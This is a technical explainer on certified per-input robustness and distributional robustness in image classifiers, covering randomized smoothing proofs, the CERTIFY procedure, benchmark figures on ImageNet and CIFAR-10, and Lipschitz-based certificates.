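# Distributional robustness and per-input certified robustness in machine learning

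## The two guarantees and how they differ

Per-input certified robustness is a proven guarantee that a model's prediction on a given input stays the same under every change to that input no larger than a stated radius. Distributional robustness means that the model's average loss or accuracy over many inputs stays acceptable when the data come from a different distribution than the training data. Some methods help with both, but a model can have either property without the other.

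### Basic terms

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, such as an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. Pairs $(x, y)$ of an input and its true label come from a data distribution $P$, which developers know only through a finite sample. A loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how bad a prediction is. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which equals 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Ordinary training picks the classifier with the lowest total loss on the training sample. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) point out in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* that this procedure makes no allowance for variation in the data.

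A perturbation is a change $\delta$ to a single input $x$, so the model receives $x' = x + \delta$. Researchers usually measure its size by a norm, most often the Euclidean length of $\delta$. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note that on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a perturbation of length 1 could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each. An adversarial example is a slightly perturbed input to which the model gives a different label. In a well-known case, noise too faint for a person to notice changes a network's label from "panda" to "gibbon".

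A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it encounters in use, such as when a model trained to drive in a simulator is used on real roads. A shift can occur without anyone tampering with individual inputs. Every image may be ordinary, and only the proportions of different kinds of image may have changed.

Adversarial training is the standard way of preparing a model for perturbations. At each step the training program searches for a perturbation within radius $r$ that raises the loss as much as possible, then updates the model on the perturbed input in place of the original. With $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the aim is

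$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r} \ell(f_\theta(x'), y)\Big].$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses projected gradient descent for the inner search. This method repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss, then moves back inside the permitted ball. The paper justifies the outer step with Danskin's theorem. For continuously differentiable functions, the gradient at the worst perturbed input gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss.

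### The guarantees in symbols

A per-input certificate at $x$ with radius $r$ is a proof of the statement

$$\text{for all } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|\le r:\quad f(x') = f(x).$$

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this a local property because it ties a radius to one particular $x$. They contrast it with global robustness, which requires that any two inputs within the stated distance get the same label unless the model abstains on at least one of them. Abstention is necessary because a classifier that uses two labels normally has a boundary between them, and two points on opposite sides of that boundary can be arbitrarily close.

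The robust radius of $x$ is the largest radius for which the local statement is true. It is very hard to compute for deep networks, so certification methods compute a lower bound, the certified radius. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the two. Since the certified radius can be smaller than the robust radius, a missing certificate is not evidence that an adversarial example exists. The method may have been too weak to find a proof.

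A distributional guarantee starts from an ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}_\varepsilon$, a set of distributions that usually contains everything within distance $\varepsilon$ of the observed data. The guarantee is a bound $B$ with

$$\text{for all } Q \in \mathcal{U}_\varepsilon:\quad \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big] \le B.$$

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is training that tries to make the worst average loss over a set of distributions as small as possible. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place it between two older traditions. Stochastic programming minimizes an average under one distribution, which is assumed to be known. Robust optimization uses no probabilities and prepares for the worst single outcome in a set. DRO uses averages, as stochastic programming does, but takes the worst case over distributions. The statistician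 Peter Huber coined the phrase "distributional robustness" in 1981, before its use in machine learning, for methods that tolerate outliers.

Such a bound is guaranteed to hold only if the distribution in use lies inside the set. The bound in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) requires that the input distribution shifts by no more than a stated Wasserstein distance (the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other) and that the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed. Without the condition on labels, the bound would need an extra term that nobody can determine from unlabelled data.

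### What each guarantee leaves out

The two guarantees differ mostly in the order of their quantifiers. In a certificate, $x$ is fixed first, and the claim then covers all $x'$ in its neighbourhood. The claim involves no distribution, so the proof holds however common or rare $x$ is. However, it covers only $x$ and its neighbourhood. The next input needs its own proof, which may hold only for a much smaller radius or may not exist.

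In a distributional guarantee, the model and the number $B$ are fixed first, and the model's average loss over inputs is then at most $B$ for every distribution $Q$ in the set, including the one least favourable to this model. Because the loss is averaged over inputs for each $Q$, success on some inputs can offset failure on others. With the 0–1 loss and $B = 0.1$, for example, the model mislabels at most a tenth of the probability mass under any $Q$ in the set, but someone with a particular image still cannot tell whether the model mislabels it.

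A certificate has a different limitation because it doesn't depend on the true label $y$. It proves that a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can be wrong. In the extreme case, *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) notes that a constant function, which returns the same label for every input, is always certifiably robust but may be useless. Cullen and colleagues make the same point with a classifier that certifies every input but has low accuracy. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls a model "adversarially robust" around $x$ if its prediction is constant there, and "robustly correct" if that constant prediction is also $y$.

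Researchers disagree about how much this gap matters in practice. Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may amount to "security theater", because the user of a deployed system does not know the true label and may be looking at an input that an attacker has already altered. The altered input can carry a valid certificate for the wrong class. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends local certification as a way to end the cycle in which new attacks defeat each new defence, and treats resistance to small norm-bounded changes as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses.

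These positions differ less than they appear to. If the model labels the clean input correctly and has a certificate there at radius $r$, no attacker limited to changes of size $r$ can make it give a wrong label. A developer who has clean, labelled examples can rely on this guarantee. However, it does not help someone who receives an unknown input find out whether anyone has tampered with it, which is the situation Cullen and colleagues have in mind.

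### Certified accuracy and average certified radius

To describe a whole model, researchers combine certificates with labels and average over a test set. Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which it has a certificate of radius at least $r$. Write $\mathrm{CR}(x)$ for the certified radius at $x$. Under a distribution $P$ the quantity is

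$$\mathrm{CA}_P(r) = \Pr_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big(f(X)=Y \text{ and } \mathrm{CR}(X)\ge r\big).$$

Cohen and colleagues report 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 for a smoothed classifier, which returns the class that a base classifier predicts most often when random noise is added to the input. The same classifier has an ordinary accuracy of 67%. Zhai and colleagues split the shortfall in certified accuracy into two errors. In this case, the classifier does not give the correct answer on 33% of the images, and on another 18% its answer is correct but not proven robust out to radius 0.5.

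Certified accuracy is a different number at each radius, so one model may lead at small radii and trail at large ones. The average certified radius, or ACR, reduces the whole curve to a single figure:

$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{CR}(x_i)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i)=y_i\}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of test inputs, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ makes every wrong prediction count as zero. ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Counting wrong predictions as zero does not stop a classifier that always returns one label from scoring well, because it is right on one class and its radius there has no limit. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough sampling, such a classifier can reach an arbitrarily large ACR.

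Both figures are averages over a test distribution, so they have the same weakness as any average, even though they are computed from proofs about single inputs.

### A worked example

Suppose that 90% of a model's inputs are photographs taken by day (group 1) and 10% are photographs taken by night (group 2). Model A labels every daytime photograph correctly, with a certificate of radius 1 for each, and gets every night-time photograph wrong. If $w$ is the share of daytime photographs, its certified accuracy at radius 1 is

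$$w\cdot 1 + (1-w)\cdot 0 = w,$$

which is 90% at the start. Now let the two groups become equally common. Certified accuracy falls to 50%, and ACR falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Every certificate is as true as it was before, because each of them concerns one daytime photograph and its surroundings, and $w$ appears in none of them. The model has not changed either. Four tenths of the probability mass has moved from a group where it succeeds to a group where it fails. Any valid bound on the error rate, over an ambiguity set that contains the even mixture, has to be at least 50%.

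Model B, by contrast, is right on 80% of the photographs in each group and has no certificates. Its accuracy is $0.8w + 0.8(1-w)$, which is 80% for every $w$, so an error bound of $B = 0.2$ holds for all mixtures of the two groups. Its certified accuracy is zero at every positive radius. The model could still be quite stable, but no proof rules out that a barely visible perturbation flips every one of its correct answers.

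| | Accuracy, 90/10 mix | Accuracy, 50/50 mix | Certified accuracy at radius 1, 90/10 mix | Certified accuracy at radius 1, 50/50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Model B | 80% | 80% | 0% | 0% |

Without an attacker, model A is more accurate as long as daytime photographs make up more than 80% of the inputs. Model B's protection is also limited, because it covers only changes in the proportions of the groups. If the harder photographs within each group become more common, its accuracy can fall below 80%.

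*Available Guardrails* (2026) reports measurements from a similar case. It studies systems that answer some inputs and decline the rest, with formal guarantees that hold for the distribution on which the system was certified. One of its datasets, CLINC, contains user requests, some of which fall outside what the system can handle. Such requests make up 6.25% of the evaluation pool but 18.18% of the official test data. When their share rises to 30%, the precision of an unadjusted policy drops to 0.753. Reweighting the data to match the new mixture exactly brings precision back to 0.935, but the system then answers only 45.5% of inputs. These guarantees are averages over a distribution, so they are no longer justified when it shifts. Model A's certificates would remain valid after the shift but would apply to fewer of the incoming inputs.

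### Proofs, training objectives and measurements

Claims of robustness also differ in how they are supported. A proved guarantee covers every perturbation or every distribution in the stated set, provided that its assumptions hold. Some proofs are deterministic, while others allow a small failure probability $\alpha$ because the method relies on random sampling. Cohen and colleagues mostly use $\alpha = 0.001$, so their procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which the classifier is not stable. Other methods give up the guarantee for each individual input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) replaces a computationally demanding certificate with a less demanding substitute and controls how often the substitute wrongly approves an input, on average over inputs. This marginal guarantee does not establish whether any particular approval is sound.

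A training objective is what the optimizer tries to minimize, but it does not guarantee anything about the trained model. Adversarial training is the clearest example. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) points out that the inner search may miss the worst perturbation, and that finding it is NP-hard (no known algorithm does it efficiently in general) for networks built from ReLUs, a very common type of unit. DRO is also a training objective, so a low worst-case loss on the training sample does not guarantee anything about new data without a further theorem. Sinha and colleagues prove one for their method, which gives a computable upper bound on the worst-case average loss.

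A measurement is a test result on particular data. If a model withstands an attack, the experimenter learns only that this attack failed, and stronger attacks later broke many defences that had passed such tests. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower limit (up to the sampling error in each). Tests under distribution shift provide no such pair of limits, only results on the available shifted datasets. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy under shift is often linearly related to accuracy on the original distribution. It concludes that any score claimed to predict behaviour under shift has to predict it better than ordinary accuracy does.

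Certified accuracy combines proof with measurement. The 49% figure for ImageNet is based on certificates for individual images, each with a small failure probability $\alpha$, but the percentage is estimated from a sample of 500 test images. Sampling alone gives it a standard error of about two percentage points, and the estimate is for photographs drawn the way ImageNet's were.

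## How randomized smoothing certifies one input

The certificates behind the 49% figure for ImageNet come from randomized smoothing, a vote over the base classifier's answers to noisy copies of the input. Let $f$ be the base classifier, and let $z$ be Gaussian noise, so that each coordinate of $z$ is an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. In symbols, the smoothed classifier $g$ is

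$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \Pr\big(f(x+z)=c\big), \qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

A small change to $x$ shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the vote shares also change only slightly. If one class leads by a wide margin, no small change can overturn the result. The method converts that margin into a certified radius around $x$, and it works for any base classifier, including large networks whose internal structure nobody can analyse.

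### Origin in differential privacy

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, took the idea from a framework for computing on databases without revealing any single record. A randomized algorithm $A$ is $(\kappa,\tau)$-differentially private if, for any two databases $d$ and $d'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

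$$\Pr(A(d)\in S)\le e^{\kappa}\Pr(A(d')\in S)+\tau .$$

When $\kappa$ and $\tau$ are small, changing one record hardly affects the distribution of outputs. Lecuyer and colleagues treat an image as the database and its pixels as the records, and replace "differ in one record" with "differ by at most a given amount in some norm". Their system, PixelDP, adds noise to the image or to the output of an early layer, then averages the network's class scores over many draws of the noise.

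Write $s_c(x)$ for the average score of class $c$, a number between 0 and 1. Privacy implies $s_c(x)\le e^{\kappa}s_c(x')+\tau$ for every permitted $x'$, and the same inequality holds with $x$ and $x'$ exchanged. After an attack, the leading class $c_A$ therefore keeps a score of at least $(s_{c_A}(x)-\tau)/e^{\kappa}$, and no rival $i$ can exceed $e^{\kappa}s_i(x)+\tau$. The prediction cannot change if the lower of these bounds for $c_A$ is still above the upper bound for every rival, which rearranges to

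$$s_{c_A}(x) > e^{2\kappa}\max_{i\neq c_A}s_i(x)+(1+e^{\kappa})\tau .$$

PixelDP was the first certified defence to work on a network of ImageNet size. However, its certified radii are smaller than necessary because the two privacy parameters describe Gaussian noise only roughly.

### The radius and its proof

Cohen and colleagues found the exact radius. Suppose that the base classifier returns class $c_A$ on noisy copies of $x$ with probability at least $p_A$, and every other class with probability at most $p_B$, where $p_A \ge p_B$. Then $g(x+\delta)=c_A$ for every perturbation $\delta$ of Euclidean length less than

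$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point with a fraction $p$ of the area under a standard bell curve to its left. It equals 0 at $p=0.5$ and about 2.33 at $p=0.99$, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1.

The proof is easiest with two classes. Fix a perturbation $\delta$. Noisy copies of the original input follow the distribution $\mathcal{N}(x,\sigma^2I)$, and noisy copies of the perturbed input follow $\mathcal{N}(x+\delta,\sigma^2I)$. We know only that $f$ returns $c_A$ with probability at least $p_A$ under the original distribution. Among all classifiers that satisfy this condition, we need to find the one that returns $c_A$ least often under the shifted distribution.

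The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best way to tell two distributions apart, gives the answer. To lose as many votes as possible after the shift, a classifier should return $c_A$ at the points where the shifted density is lowest relative to the original one. For two Gaussians with the same $\sigma$, the ratio of the densities at a point $x'$ is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta^{\top}(x'-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

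which depends only on how far $x'$ lies in the direction of $\delta$. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at a right angle to $\delta$. For its vote share at $x$ to be $p_A$, the boundary must lie at distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. Moving the input by $\delta$ brings it closer to the boundary by $\|\delta\|$, and the vote share falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

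This is above one half exactly when $\|\delta\|<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With more than two classes, by the same argument, a rival's share can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\|\delta\|/\sigma)$. Setting this bound equal to the lowest possible share of $c_A$ gives the formula for $r$.

The worst case is an actual classifier, so nobody can prove a larger radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone. The formula is exact when $f$ is linear. A neural network has curved boundaries, so its smoothed version may be stable well beyond $r$.

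*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves the same result without looking for a worst classifier. It shows that for any class with vote share $p$, moving the input by $\|\delta\|$ changes $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ by at most $\|\delta\|/\sigma$. The gap in $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ between the leader and the runner-up therefore shrinks by at most $2\|\delta\|/\sigma$, so it cannot close before $\|\delta\|$ reaches $r$.

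### The CERTIFY procedure

For a neural network, no one can compute $p_A$ exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling, with a procedure named CERTIFY:

1. Run the base classifier on a small number of noisy copies of $x$ (they use 100) and pick the most frequent class as the candidate $c_A$.
2. Run it on a much larger number $n$ of new noisy copies (they use 100,000) and count the votes $k$ for the candidate.
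3. Compute a lower bound $\underline{p_A}$ that is at or below the true $p_A$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$.
4. If $\underline{p_A}$ is above one half, return the candidate with radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. Otherwise abstain.

Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence bound for a proportion. The bound is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or more votes out of $n$ would occur with probability exactly $\alpha$. If the true probability were any lower, a count this high would have probability below $\alpha$. The bound is a quantile of the beta distribution, $\underline{p_A}=\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}(\alpha;\,k,\,n-k+1)$. It doesn't rely on a large-sample approximation, so the stated $\alpha$ is valid for every $n$.

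The two samples have to be separate because the class that wins the first may lead partly by luck, which would inflate a bound computed from the same votes. If step 1 picks the wrong class, its lower bound from the new votes will normally fall below one half, and the procedure will abstain instead of issuing a false certificate.

Step 4 also simplifies the formula by assuming that a single rival has all the remaining probability, so $p_B=1-\underline{p_A}$. This can lose much of the radius that the full formula would certify. On a problem with many classes, the leader might have 45% of the votes and every rival at most 1%. The full formula with $\sigma=0.5$ gives a radius of 0.55, but CERTIFY abstains because 45% is less than half.

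Suppose $\sigma=0.5$, $n=100{,}000$, $\alpha=0.001$, and 99,000 of the votes agree. The observed share is 0.99 and the Clopper–Pearson bound is about 0.989. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.989)\approx2.29$, the certified radius is about 1.145. If $p_A$ were known to be exactly 0.99, the radius would be 1.163, so sampling uncertainty reduces the radius only slightly.

Estimating from a finite sample reduces the certified radius more when the votes are unanimous. The lower bound is then $\alpha^{1/n}=0.001^{1/100000}\approx0.99993$, and the radius is $0.5\times3.81\approx1.91$. This is the largest radius the procedure can return with these settings, even for a base classifier that gives the same answer everywhere and so has an infinite true radius. The maximum grows slowly with the number of samples, from about 1.60 with 10,000 to 2.17 with a million. Plots of certified accuracy against radius fall abruptly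 to zero at this maximum.

### What the certificate assumes

The theorem covers only perturbations of bounded Euclidean length. A sticker on a stop sign, an example from Lecuyer and colleagues, changes a small group of pixels by a large amount, so its length can easily exceed the radius. The noise level must also be the same at $x$ and at every perturbed version of $x$. If a system chooses $\sigma$ based on the input, an attacker may be able to change it, and the theorem no longer applies without further work.

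The noise has to be drawn fresh each time because the confidence bound requires independent draws. Also, a system that reused one known list of noise vectors would be a deterministic classifier, and an attacker could search directly for its weak points.

The failure probability $\alpha$ applies to each certificate separately. With $\alpha=0.001$, a batch of 10,000 certificates could contain up to ten false ones on average. A developer who wants 99.9% confidence that all 500 certificates in a batch are correct can divide $\alpha$ by 500. In the example above, this lowers the largest radius that can be certified only from about 1.9 to 1.8.

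The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier $g$, not the base classifier, which may still change its answer under a tiny perturbation. Because $g$ is defined by exact probabilities, a deployed system can only approximate it. Cohen and colleagues do this with PREDICT, a procedure that needs less computation than certification. It takes a vote over noisy copies of the input and returns the winner only if its lead passes a statistical test; otherwise it abstains. The chance that it returns a class other than $g(x)$ is at most $\alpha$. On ImageNet with $\sigma=0.25$, a prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, but PREDICT abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker who stays within the certified radius cannot change $g$'s answer, but may be able to bring the vote close to a tie and make PREDICT abstain most of the time.

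### Base classifiers that tolerate noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier labels noisy images correctly. The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has $d=150{,}528$ colour values, so noise with $\sigma=0.5$ has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt d\approx194$, roughly a hundred times the largest radius in the example. Training only on clean photographs does not prepare a network for this much noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that on ImageNet at $\sigma=0.5$, smoothing gave an accuracy of 0.4% for a classifier trained without noise and 56.5% for one trained with noise.

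The simplest remedy is noise training, in which the developer adds Gaussian noise of the same $\sigma$ to every training image. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks this way and had to give up accuracy to certify larger radii. The classifier that produced the 49% figure used $\sigma=0.25$ and could certify only small radii. With $\sigma=1$ they could certify radii of 3 and more, but ordinary accuracy fell from 67% to 44%.

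Salman and colleagues add adversarial training, with an attack designed for the smoothed model. Let $F(x)_y$ be the probability that the base network gives to the true label $y$. Their attack searches within a ball around $x$ for the $x'$ that maximizes

$$-\log\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[F(x'+z)_y\big].$$

An earlier attack maximized $\mathbb{E}_z[-\log F(x'+z)_y]$, with the logarithm inside the average, and worked poorly. There, a few noisy copies on which the network is badly wrong can dominate the average, although they hardly affect the vote. The new objective is the loss of the averaged prediction. The program estimates its gradient from one to eight noise samples, uses it to find the perturbed image, and trains the base network on noisy copies of that image.

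With the same ResNet-50 network as Cohen and colleagues, certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network gave noticeably lower certified accuracy, because it protects the network's answers on clean images but does little for the vote on noisy ones. The training is heuristic, but CERTIFY computes the certificates afterwards, and they are valid however the network was trained.

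Another approach leaves the classifier alone and cleans the image. In denoised smoothing, a denoiser $D$ removes the noise before the classifier sees the image. The combination $f(D(x+z))$ is just another base classifier, so the theorem applies to it unchanged. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) uses a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser, with no new training. Diffusion models generate images by learning to remove noise. In training they see mixtures

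$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,z_0,$$

where $z_0$ is standard Gaussian noise and $a_t$ falls from near 1 towards 0 as the step number $t$ rises. Dividing by $\sqrt{a_t}$ leaves the image plus noise of standard deviation $\sqrt{(1-a_t)/a_t}$. The defence picks the step at which this equals $\sigma$, rescales the noisy image to match, and has the model estimate the noise. Subtracting the estimate $\hat z$ gives

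$$\hat x=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\hat z}{\sqrt{a_t}}=x+\sigma\,(z_0-\hat z).$$

A diffusion model normally removes noise over many small steps, but the defence does it in one. This is faster, and it avoids errors that build up from step to step. *DiffSmooth* (2023) gives a theoretical reason why one step is enough. The one-step output approximates the average of the images the full process would generate, and under mild conditions that average is close to the original.

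The last formula implies that the cleaned image differs from the original by $\sigma$ times the error in the noise estimate. The classifier therefore receives slightly distorted images that it never saw in training, which is a distribution shift inside the certification pipeline. This shift cannot make a certificate false, but it reduces the winning class's share of the votes and so shrinks the radius. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) measured the distance between original and cleaned images for 3,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and found that it grows with $\sigma$.

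Their remedy is to train the classifier on the distortions that mislead it most. For each training image, the program draws random noise, changes it in the direction that raises the classification loss, denoises the noisy image, and trains on the result. Their main results need only one such change to the noise. On CIFAR-10, with networks of equal size, the method certifies 46.6% of images at radius 1, against 39.6% for the adversarial training of Salman and colleagues. At radius 0.25 it certifies fewer, 69.6% against 74.9%. Denoising therefore seems most useful when the noise is strong.

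### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training (Cohen and colleagues) | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Diffusion denoising, classifier unchanged (tests by Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 62% | 54% | 30% |
| Diffusion denoising, classifier fine-tuned on randomly noised and denoised images (same tests) | 68% | 59% | 39% |
| Diffusion denoising, classifier fine-tuned on the worst distortions (same tests) | 74% | 64% | 40% |

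Hedayatnia and colleagues' fine-tuned classifier certifies 29% of images at radius 3, compared with 12% for noise training in 2019. Not all of this progress comes from better smoothing. The 2019 result used a ResNet-50, while the newer ones use a diffusion model with 552 million parameters followed by a more modern classifier with 87 million. Hedayatnia and colleagues also tested only 100 ImageNet images, so a figure of 74% has a standard error of more than four percentage points. At radius 2, their classifier certifies just one more image than the simpler fine-tuning. Its lead of six or seven images at radii 0.5, 1.5 and 3 is more convincing.

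Every row in the table uses the best noise level for each radius, so a row does not describe one model. With the 10,000 samples Hedayatnia and colleagues used, a classifier with $\sigma=0.5$ cannot certify any radius above 1.6. The entries for radius 2 must therefore come from a classifier with stronger noise and lower ordinary accuracy.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, try to avoid this choice by letting the noise level depend on the input. Building on Salman and colleagues' version of the theorem, they prove that the certificate remains valid if $\sigma$ is constant throughout the certified ball. To establish that $\sigma$ is constant, they also smooth the model that picks the noise level from a short list, and CERTIFY gives a radius within which its choice cannot change. Another smoothed model then classifies the image with the chosen noise and gets its own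 radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the failure probabilities add up, so each part runs at $\alpha/2$. On CIFAR-10 the procedure took 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 for standard smoothing.

On ImageNet, the method of Sun and colleagues certifies 60.6% of images at radius 0.5, 48.0% at radius 1, 33.6% at radius 1.5 and 17.0% at radius 2. They report relative gains of 9% to 17% at the three smaller radii over an earlier method with input-dependent noise. A plain diffusion-denoised classifier with $\sigma$ fixed at 0.5 does better at those radii, with 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%. It certifies nothing at radius 2, where a classifier with $\sigma=1$ reaches 24.0%. One of the two fixed levels therefore beats the adaptive method at each radius. The adaptive method is still useful to people who don't know in advance which radius they need, because it gives them a single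 model that is reasonably good over the whole range.

### The cost of sampling

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies on a graphics card of the time. Certification has remained slow even on newer hardware because networks are larger. Lin and colleagues measured 123.5 seconds per image for standard smoothing on an A100, a data-centre processor. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobby computer, even a compact CIFAR-10 network took 691 seconds.

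With better confidence bounds, sampling can stop early when the outcome is already clear, without weakening the guarantee. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, one such method took 24.9 seconds per ImageNet image and certified 45.6% of images at radius 0.5, practically the same as the 45.4% for standard smoothing.

Laplace-bridged smoothing runs the network once on the clean image, instead of on noisy copies, and approximates the network's internal features as a linear function of the noise. This gives an approximate Gaussian distribution for the class scores, which a formula converts into a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over lists of class probabilities). The program draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, counts how often each class has the highest probability, and applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to the counts. A certificate takes 10.8 seconds on ImageNet.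 With a classifier trained without noise, the reported accuracy is 67.0%, and the reported certified accuracy is 58.2% at radius 0.5 and 46.5% at radius 1.

These figures do not belong in the table above because the radius theorem applies to the base classifier's votes on real noisy copies, while the confidence bound here applies to samples from an approximation. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the distribution it replaces when the variance of the class scores is small. However, their bound on the difference contains a constant whose value they do not give, omits the error from treating the network as linear, and is not used to calculate the radius. The linear approximation also assumes small noise, but the noise here is large, with a length of 194.

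The paper's own measurements give another reason for doubt. With the vote taken on real noisy copies at the same $\sigma$, a classifier trained without noise got only 0.4% of ImageNet images right. A smoothed classifier with that accuracy cannot have a certified accuracy of 58.2%. The method may give a useful fast estimate of stability, but the theorem does not guarantee its radii. Other substitutes that need less computation openly replace the guarantee for each input with one that holds on average.

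### High-dimensional inputs

The formula for $r$ does not contain the dimension $d$, which is a weakness when an attacker can change every pixel a little. If each of the $d$ colour values can change by up to $s$, the perturbation can be as long as $s\sqrt d$. For an ImageNet photograph $\sqrt d$ is about 388, so a radius of 1 covers simultaneous changes of at most $1/388$ to every value, or two thirds of one brightness level out of 255. To cover changes of 8 levels, $r$ would have to be about 12.2. With 100,000 unanimous votes $r$ is $3.81\sigma$, so $\sigma$ would have to be at least 3.2 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. That much noise would make almost every image unrecognizable. Blum and colleagues argued in 2020 that random smoothing might therefore be unable to certify high-dimensional images against such changes.

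Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images also tolerate more noise. Shrinking an image from 224 to 56 pixels a side by averaging blocks of 16 pixels divides the noise by four, so the larger image can tolerate four times the $\sigma$, which gives four times the radius. This answers the worry that a given radius means less on a larger image, but it does not improve protection per pixel, because $\sqrt d$ is also four times as large.

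No one can prove a larger radius from the vote shares under one Gaussian alone, so further progress requires either a different kind of noise or more information about the base classifier. Double sampling, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2022, gets more information by measuring the vote a second time under a different noise distribution, such as a Gaussian restricted to shorter noise vectors. The worst classifier in the Neyman–Pearson argument, with its flat boundary, would produce a particular vote share in that second measurement. If the observed share is higher, the base classifier cannot be the worst one, and the proof can extend to a larger radius. Li and colleagues show that the radius can then grow in proportion to $\sqrt d$, which would keep the protection per pixel constant as images get larger. Their result requires the base classifier to be right on essentially all noisy copies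 within a certain distance of the input, a condition that real networks meet for only some images.

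## Certificates without random sampling

Smoothing produces certificates because noise limits how fast the vote can change as the input moves. A developer can also build a network whose own scores change slowly, or calculate from the weights how far the scores can move. Both approaches are deterministic, so their certificates have no failure probability $\alpha$.

### The radius from a score margin

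A classifier network computes a score $s_c(x)$ for each class $c$ and returns the class with the highest score. The network is $L$-Lipschitz if a change to the input never moves the list of scores by more than $L$ times the length of that change:

$$\|s(x')-s(x)\|\le L\,\|x'-x\|.$$

Let $M(x)$ be the margin, the gap between the highest score and the second highest. The most efficient way to close the gap is to lower the leader's score and raise the rival's by the same amount $t$. The scores then move a distance of $\sqrt2\,t$ while the gap shrinks by $2t$, which is $\sqrt2$ times that distance. A perturbation $\delta$ can therefore reduce the margin by at most $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$, and the prediction cannot change while $\|\delta\|$ is below

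$$r=\frac{M(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that smoothing fits the same pattern, because the radius in Salman and colleagues' proof is also a margin divided by the fastest rate at which that margin can shrink.

An example is a network with two inputs, two classes and two layers. The first layer doubles $x_1$ and halves $x_2$, a ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the second layer halves the first value and doubles the second. For the input $(3,1)$ the scores are 3 and 1, so the margin is 2. The scalings in the two layers cancel, so the network never enlarges a change to its input, and $L=1$. The radius is $2/\sqrt2\approx1.41$, which is exactly the distance to $(2,2)$, the nearest point where the classes tie.

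Computing $L$ exactly for a real network is NP-hard, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes, so certifiers multiply the constants of the layers instead. The constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. In the example, each layer can double a length, so the product is $2\times2=4$ and the certified radius falls to 0.35. With ten such pairs in a row, the network still computes the same function, but the product is about a million.

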